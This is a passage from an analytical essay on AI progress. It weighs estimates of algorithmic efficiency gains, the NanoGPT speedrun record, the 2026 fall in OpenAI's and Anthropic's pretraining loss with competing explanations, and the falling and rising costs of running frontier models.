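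So the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 shouldn't be applied to the largest models. The result still weakens the case that large ideas explain most progress in AI capabilities, because the training text improved through a long series of better filters and larger collections. Researchers can judge such changes by training a model on each version and comparing scores. AI systems could take over this kind of work, but they would be selecting from a limited supply of human writing, and the experiment didn't test whether text written by AI could extend that supply.

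### Byrnes's accounting and the objections to it

Byrnes, who advocates a brain-like algorithm, gives an even lower estimate of ordinary algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, total less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He admits that he has never trained an LLM.

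He puts everything else in separate categories. One is methods that let models handle longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. Another is fitting programs more closely to particular chips, where gains are limited because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. A third is better data, and a fourth is changes, such as reinforcement learning, that give a model new abilities rather than make it cheaper to train.

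Byrnes uses this scheme to dispute two popular figures. He thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly a product of the transformer's growing lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that better methods were improving efficiency about 4-fold a year in 2025, and Byrnes suspects that this figure involves double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore that share to 60%, they may report a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. But anyone who has already counted the new chips as additional compute would then count the same improvement twice.

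A third estimate, based on the falling cost of running models, is also about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement between training-cost and running-cost estimates as a reason to pool them. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. He attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, so small models improve whenever large ones do. If he is right, the pooled figure is weak evidence of how fast the core algorithms are improving.

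As a check, he looked at nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. The original cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price has fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these factors to show that his account could fit, and other combinations would fit as well.

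Readers of the essay raised several objections. One listed 15 techniques used by DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI companies, that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The reader estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques were important but came after the period the paper covered. Byrnes then raised his own estimate, on which much of his argument depends, from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

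Another reader objected to leaving out reinforcement learning, since a small model trained this way can match a much larger one trained only on text, which looks like a gain in efficiency by any ordinary definition. Byrnes answered that the eight-month figure measures how well models predict text and so doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which he didn't mean to belittle. That fairly defends his criticism of the figure. But people who want to know when AGI will arrive care about what models can do, and his 10-fold estimate leaves out much of that progress since 2024.

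A third objection was that the 2024 study included many models of different sizes from each year after 2018, which should make it possible to separate the effect of time from that of scale. Byrnes replied that he thought readers easily misunderstand the result, and that he wasn't claiming the study contained a mistake. The ablations support him, since they showed very little difference between an early transformer and a modern one.

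Byrnes cares about this record because he argues that AGI will arrive suddenly. His critics expect the first version of any new paradigm to be very inefficient and to need years of improvement. Byrnes thinks researchers usually get close to the limit of a method quickly, and he sees the short list of improvements to the transformer as an example. The record only partly supports him, because developers needed about five years and expensive training runs to discover that they were dividing their compute badly. He doesn't consider the history of LLMs very strong evidence either way.

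### Seventy-seven records for one small model

Researchers have to reconstruct most of this history from papers, but the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to test AI agents, has a complete public record. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Each record was on average only about 4.6% faster than the one before (31^(1/77) ≈ 1.046).

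A researcher working with Claude sorted the records by how original they were. Changes that needed little or moderate expertise produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, or almost nine-tenths of it on a logarithmic scale. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The deeper ideas together contributed only about 1.5-fold. Contestants introduced the best known of these, Muon, in the third record, and Moonshot later used it to train its large model Kimi K2.

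| Where the idea came from | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

The contest's results were almost bound to look like the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found, because contestants started with a transformer and never changed the scale, so neither of the two largest gains could appear. An easy contribution may also rest on a difficult idea that someone else had already worked out, as the software library did. Early contestants mostly borrowed from published research, and invented ideas became much more common later, when there was less left to borrow.

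Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were fairly simple changes, though one agent found a bug that people had missed for months: the program was silently ignoring one of its settings. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and nobody knows how much help the agents had or how often they failed.

The speedrun supports the gradual view within a narrow setting. Once researchers have settled on a design and a scale, they can keep finding small gains for years, and these add up. But the record leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how much work each gain required.

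### Small teams and large laboratories

Magic, a small company that wants to automate AI research, says it has combined many such gains at a much larger scale. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with about a fiftieth of the compute, worth roughly $500,000. The company then trained a better model for about $4 million. It started with a few big bets but attributes the progress to "tens of changes" to the network, the optimizer, the training objective and the data.

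This is Magic's account of its own recipe, and the company hasn't said what most of the changes were. Its advantage varied with the subject and the rival model, from 12-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Even 12-fold exceeds the 10-fold gain that Byrnes allows for all core improvements since 2018, and Magic's rivals were already using many of those improvements. Some of Magic's gain comes from data, which Byrnes counts separately, so the result doesn't refute him. But it makes it harder to believe that developers had nearly run out of ways to improve the transformer.

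Small teams can make up for a lack of chips through careful work on known methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found the same in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after allowing for compute and release date. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers typically did. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

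Small teams benefit most when they are catching up. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score on the exam fell 50-fold over the period, and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the most efficient model at each level of ability and puts the yearly gain at 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023–2025. This estimate includes training after pretraining, and latecomers can also learn from published methods and the output of stronger models. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year across the literature, but the two ends measure different things. The high figures show how quickly others can reproduce an ability, and they are a poor guide to how quickly anyone can create a new one.

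Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. Over the period they studied, the compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The latest top model in their data was GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning may have changed compute's share since then.

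A small team could still discover the next large idea. The transformer beats the LSTM even at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in seconds. A team with very little compute could therefore have seen that the transformer was better, but could not have known that its advantage would grow to several hundred-fold. Chinchilla scaling would have been much harder to find, because the old and new scaling rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP. Some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and a team that could train only small models would discard those methods.

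Magic tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and keeps it only if the trend suggests it will help at full size. It found that many tricks improve tiny models but do nothing for big ones. A large laboratory can run the same test over a wider range and much closer to the size of its final model. It also gains more from any method whose advantage grows with scale. To overtake it, a small team would need an algorithm that works extremely well with little compute. Byrnes expects this of his brain-like algorithm, but it was not true of either of the two largest past gains.

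A large laboratory's advantage depends on continued growth in compute. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues to compare progress in the largest training runs with progress at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the largest runs and about every 13 months at constant compute. Nearly all of the progress at constant compute came from the switch to the transformer, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips would need another advance that large to keep up even the slower pace.

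## Whether the fall in pretraining loss in 2026 was a breakthrough

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits to it. AI companies normally keep these measurements secret. The loss barely changed for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026.

Each of the three views can explain such a fall. Somebody at OpenAI may have found a much better algorithm. The company may have made a series of ordinary improvements that only look sudden. Or AI systems may have begun to speed up the research.

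### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own private code, which it keeps out of their training data. Because the code has never been public, a model can't score well by memorizing it. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, records their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from learning to compress an enormous amount of text, which is mathematically the same task as predicting it. He gives these figures:

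| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token (e^−loss) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where he expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The rise from 40% to 47% per token compounds over a long text. For a passage of 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million times as high as GPT-4 does (e^(100 × 0.15)). Most of the improvement has to come from tokens that are hard to predict, because the average also includes many that any model can predict, such as a closing bracket.

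There is no known formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectations for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 are therefore informed guesses.

### A jump that the loss misses

Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which happens afterward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows how much this leaves out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

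| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

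Epoch AI estimates that the index has recently risen by 16.6 points a year. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this rise sped up by 90% in April 2024, so the earlier rate was about 8.7 points a year. If Anthropic's version has the same scale, 22 points equal about two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, and o3 came out only eleven months after GPT-4o. However, the scale is somewhat arbitrary, so a point near 150 may not represent as much progress as one near 130.

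Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress the loss generally misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their capability scores from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models, but if it does, a laboratory could make a major advance in reinforcement learning without changing its loss curve.

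### How sharp the break was

Two days after OpenAI published its data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR. Up to February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. To get from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, OpenAI would need

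at the old rate: 0.07 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 3.2 years

at the new rate: 0.07 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.45 years, or a little over five months

The old rate of 0.022 a year is a poor guide to normal progress, though, because it averages a steep fall and a long stall. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out no more than about a year apart. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years newer than GPT-4, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The pace of 2026 is at most about twice as fast as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

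The new rate is uncertain because it depends on the few models that OpenAI released in about nine months, which are too few to distinguish a lasting change of pace from one or two large steps. METR plotted one unreleased OpenAI model but left it out of the fit. That model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall had not stopped by November.

### Whether the fall is real

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

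Ord also objected that the test consists of code. Developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the models could have improved at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) had a related concern in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. In their experiment combining each year's training recipe with each year's text, they did not use loss at all, because they thought it would be unfair to compare models trained on different text by their loss on a single dataset.

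Ivanov's results ease this worry a little. He measured his 19 models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than anything in their training data. The three losses rose and fell together, and his main result hardly changed whichever one he used. But his models came from other companies, so we can't use his results to work out how much OpenAI changed its own mixture of training text in 2026.

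A further problem is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss over a file is 900. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If another tokenizer splits it into 900 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, although the model has predicted the file equally well. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

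Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, because a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens. Some of the stall after GPT-4 would then not be real, and the break in 2026 would be less sharp. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall. So the fall is probably real, though the sevenfold change of pace probably exaggerates it.

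### Four explanations and their predictions

Four things could have lowered the loss, and they would have different effects on later models and on other companies:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms or training text | The new methods beat the old ones even with the old amount of compute |
| Help from AI systems | Improvements keep coming faster as the AI systems get better |
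| More compute | New models lie on the old curve of loss against compute |
| Two years of delayed improvements arriving together | The fall slows when the backlog runs out, and companies without a backlog show no break at that time |

#### More compute

OpenAI hasn't plotted its losses against compute, but a rough calculation is possible. Its staff said in the discussion recorded in *GPT 4.5* that they thought of each whole version number as a hundredfold step in scale. Half a version number should then be about a tenfold step. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowered it by only about 0.034. The fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 would therefore need an increase in effective compute of

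10^(0.15 ÷ 0.08) ≈ 75-fold, if scale helps as much as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

10^(0.15 ÷ 0.034) ≈ 26,000-fold, if it helps only as much as it did from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

Chips can account for some of this. If 100,000 of the GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 90 days, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 40 times the compute used for GPT-4. Better methods would then have to account for the rest, a gain of between twofold and about 650-fold.

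Algorithms normally improve about threefold a year, which would have brought a gain of roughly fiftyfold between GPT-4's release and the autumn of 2026. That is well inside the range, so the loss OpenAI reached in 2026 may be no lower than steady progress since 2023 would have produced. The actual gain could also be several times larger than that, or smaller, because the calculation depends on a loose naming convention and a guess about chips.

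At Anthropic, extra compute seems to explain less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That limit is only five times the compute used for GPT-4, so those models must owe much of their ability to better methods, better data or reinforcement learning.

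#### Delayed improvements

The LessWrong user gw thinks publicly known events explain most of the fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no flagship model used. OpenAI's model Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break, and Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

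The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining at five or six months. That gap would have given OpenAI time to fix its pretraining, apply the backlog and then train larger models on chips it already had. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out, but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

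This explanation fits the stall better than the others do. People who expect gradual progress should also favor it, because the research itself would have been steady. Its weakness is that the loss was still falling in November. A two-year backlog should run out, and the unreleased model suggests that either it had not yet run out or OpenAI had found something more.

#### Help from AI systems

The size of the break doesn't rule out the explanation that AI sped up OpenAI's progress. METR credited AI with most of the doubling of pace at Anthropic. If AI had also doubled OpenAI's old rate of 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by 0.044 a year, far short of 0.156, but that old rate includes the stall. Doubling the pace of the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would be enough to reach 0.156.

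The timing counts against it more strongly. Models that came out around February 2026 relied on research done in 2025, and METR thinks factors other than AI mattered more even late that year, at least at Anthropic. Pachocki says only that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he evidently doesn't think the fall in loss in 2026 was one. AI systems may well have helped with the later models, but they more plausibly explain why the fall continued than why it started.

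#### A better algorithm

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell over several models, which suggests several changes rather than one new algorithm. A single algorithm would probably lower the loss once, after which it would fall at its old pace. Mowshowitz dates the improvement from GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so much of the fall came after GPT-5.5.

An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale, like the transformer, could also produce this pattern as training runs grew. But Magic's large saving in compute came from many changes rather than one discovery, and OpenAI has far more researchers to find such changes.

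Even if OpenAI did find such an algorithm, it would not be the kind that Byrnes expects, because the models in OpenAI's data are still LLMs that learn by predicting text. Someone who believes that LLMs can never reach AGI would not have a reason to change their mind just because LLMs have become better at prediction.

### Anthropic's curve

On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. (Kaplan also disputes Pachocki's proposal to limit development by loss.)

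Anthropic's November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors. It was also much more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on release, according to 机器之心.

Anthropic's loss also fell sharply, which makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's test sample caused OpenAI's fall. OpenAI's two lost years can't have affected Anthropic, so gw's explanation covers at most OpenAI's fall. But the fall in Anthropic's loss depends heavily on one model, which may simply be much larger than the company's earlier ones. McCandlish's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP applied to models released in 2026, so we can't use it to estimate the compute used for this model.

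If one idea had spread quickly between the laboratories, their pretraining losses should have fallen at about the same time. Anthropic's sharpest fall came about nine months after the break in OpenAI's curve. That is long enough for Anthropic to have either copied an idea or found its own, so the timing doesn't show which happened.

### Each laboratory sped up at a different time

A similar puzzle arose in 2024, when AI capabilities began improving faster while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in April, and growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% in October. Reasoning models explain the difference, since their gains came from reinforcement learning.

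In its later study, Epoch AI tested eight curves on each of four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted the following six months. On the three measures that sped up, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

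That pattern fits a new method better than a feedback loop in which progress keeps accelerating. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, though, so the test doesn't rule out such a loop. The three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can grade the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at it and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

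Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist (2024), looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024 and still in use. Only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024. Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, also about twofold. Each company sped up once, so the field as a whole did not speed up twice and end up four times as fast. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later, and METR may have been wrong to credit so much of it to AI.

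Anthropic's progress may also include a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and found that a sudden gain from the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits them quite well. METR had rejected a different model, a jump with no change of pace.

Together with the two loss curves, this makes four breaks in about two and a half years: in OpenAI's capabilities in 2024, in Anthropic's capabilities in late 2025, in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 and in Anthropic's loss that November. Breaks would be scattered like this if each laboratory adopted major improvements on its own schedule. AI help with research could have contributed to the last three, which came after programming agents had become useful, but it can't explain the first.

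The comparison shows how easily one company's delay or catching up can look like a change in the whole field. It doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect that loss. Delayed improvements and larger training runs are the most likely explanation for the February break in OpenAI's trend, and a single algorithmic breakthrough is less likely.

### Data that would decide

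The most useful missing number is the compute used to train each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates. More compute would explain the fall if the new models lay on the curve for earlier models, but better methods or data would have to explain the difference if they lay well below it.

To separate methods from scale, OpenAI could train a model with its 2026 methods and its 2025 budget, as Davidson proposes for measuring algorithmic progress. It could also remove the main changes one at a time, preferably at several model sizes to detect an algorithm whose benefit depends on scale. If one change accounted for most of the gain, that would suggest a breakthrough, whereas a gain spread across many changes, most of them dating from 2024 and 2025, would suggest a backlog. Records of who proposed and tested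 each change would help measure how much AI systems contributed.

The measurement problems are easier to solve. OpenAI could report its loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and repeat the test on new web pages and scientific papers as well as code. An outside evaluator could test Anthropic's models on the same text in the same way, which would make the heights of the two companies' loss curves comparable.

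Even without any of these data, later models will provide some evidence. If the new rate holds, OpenAI's loss should fall from 0.76 to about 0.69 in a little over five months, which would count against gw's explanation. If the company has merely caught up and returns to its old average rate, the loss will be about 0.75 by then. But a result near 0.75 would be ambiguous if OpenAI had deliberately held back its next model.

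## What such a system would cost to run

A model's loss and test scores don't measure what it costs to use. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles that most people can solve. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%, about as well as people do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

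AGI could start out the same way. A laboratory needs its system to do a job only once to show that it can, and may spend whatever that takes, but an employer has to pay for every job and will compare the cost with a worker's salary.

### The parts of the bill

Three quantities determine what a task costs:

cost = tokens used × compute per token × price of compute

A network performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses a trillion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A million tokens would then cost

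10⁶ × 2 × 10¹² ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸) × $3 ≈ $1.67

Companies charge far more than this for their best models, partly to pay for research, training and profit. But chips also do much less useful work than the calculation assumes when they generate text, because they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Byrnes quotes figures in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) for a GPU of 2022 that could perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes. If each parameter takes up one byte and the chip uses it for two operations, serving a single user takes only 0.2% of the chip's computing capacity. An operator can use much more of that capacity by processing about 500 requests together and using each fetched parameter for all of them.

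Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over about seven years, starting with GPT-2, models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together, these increases would have made the hardest tasks 400 million times as expensive to run if methods had not improved and chips had not become cheaper.

Some of those tokens go into longer reasoning and some into repeated attempts. In the expensive o3 run, the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of 6, which accounts for nearly all of the extra computing. Repeated attempts become very expensive on long tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of going wrong each minute and completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would need 16 attempts on average to complete a four-hour task, and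 somebody would have to recognize which one worked.

Developers can bring the cost down again in several ways. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists distillation, training that makes reasoning shorter, and programs that use memory more efficiently. Sparse models such as mixtures of experts also reduce the computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models were often the best value at moderate and high prices, while ordinary dense models remained the cheapest way to get a low score. They caution that the sparse models were also newer, so other improvements may have helped.

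Epoch AI gives an example of these methods' combined effect. In April 2025 the small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell about ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

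### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

*The Price of Progress* gives a broader estimate, using data from April 2024 to November 2025 on three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged for them. They then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

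On the science and mathematics tests, the cost fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To find out how much of this came from better methods, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can serve and which therefore carry little markup. The cost of a given science score on these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 1.43, leaving 3.22 for algorithms. The difference between open-weight models and all models suggests that competition contributed the rest:

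3.22 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

"Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation. The threefold rate describes only the best-value models, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller fall than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. The software data were so sparse that they were consistent with no fall. Still, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the cost of running models as the ideal measure of efficiency and gives this estimate half the weight in its pooled rate.

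Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, which is the most useful finding for AGI. The price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. A new ability is usually expensive because its developers have had no time to make it cheaper, so the first savings come easily.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, progress on the science test was about half as fast. Progress on mathematics and software was only slightly slower, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer longer.

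### What leading models cost now

In November 2026 the two leading American companies charged the same price for their flagship models:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the others from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Fable 5.1 and the original GPT-6 Astra had each cost $10 and $50, so the flagship price fell by a fifth. Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring, cost more than twice as much as its successor, Mythos 5.

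Prices per token can mislead. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 cost the same per token, but when Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both through its main set of tests, Astra matched Fable's score at about 40% of the cost per task, evidently because it used much less text to reach an answer. The cost also depends on which effort setting the user chooses. An average task in the same tests cost $0.82 with Astra at low effort and up to four times as much at the most expensive setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, so the cost of a task has probably fallen by more than the price list suggests.

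These prices are low compared with wages. The human engineer in Ord's comparison costs $120 an hour. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 54 tokens a second, or 194,000 an hour, which cost less than $10 at the launch price. Agents also have to reread their notes. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, so an agent that reread 200,000 tokens a hundred times an hour would add $4. An AGI that ran like today's models would therefore be cheap, but it would become uneconomical if it needed dozens of parallel streams of reasoning or a far larger network.

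### Whether longer reasoning bought the recent gains

Ord worries that progress has already begun to depend on such spending. When METR measures a model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time), it lets the model keep working until further spending stops helping. Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what is possible, not what is practical. If the cost of an hour's worth of work is rising, a forecast that extends METR's trend will give dates for new abilities that are years before most people can afford to use them.

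He tested this with a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against its spending. For every model he found the "sweet spot", the point at which the model does an hour's worth of human work for the least money. The cost at that point ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

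The hourly cost rises steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. However, the high figures for OpenAI's models puzzled him, because METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an unusually expensive model.

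The AI safety organization Redwood Research takes the opposite view in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. It later supported this view with an analysis of METR's individual test runs, dividing the cost of each successful run by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks close to the limit of what a leading model could do, the ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as models improved.

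Limiting spending to one thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed the trend either. Under that limit, the length of task that models could complete had still doubled about every three months since 2024.

The two analyses disagree because Ord divides the spending on his chart, which is the most a model may use on any one task, by the model's average horizon. Raising that limit from $10 helps GPT-5 mainly on tasks of four hours or more, and its successes there increase its average horizon. The resulting horizon is about two hours, but GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of only $1.29. Redwood Research calculates that a method like his overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, and errors that vary this much could easily create a false trend.

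Redwood's method is also biased, because it counts only successes, and models are more likely to succeed at cheap tasks. Including failures raised the figures for o1 and o3 but left those for most other models about the same. The 3% also leaves out the cost of finding out which attempts succeeded. METR's programs check this automatically, but an employer might need to pay someone to do it. Still, Redwood has much better evidence on whether rising hourly costs explain the trend, and it suggests that they don't.

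Ord gives another reason why costs could stay high. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so each gain raises the cost of every run. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute (100 × 100) to match a hundredfold increase in reasoning.

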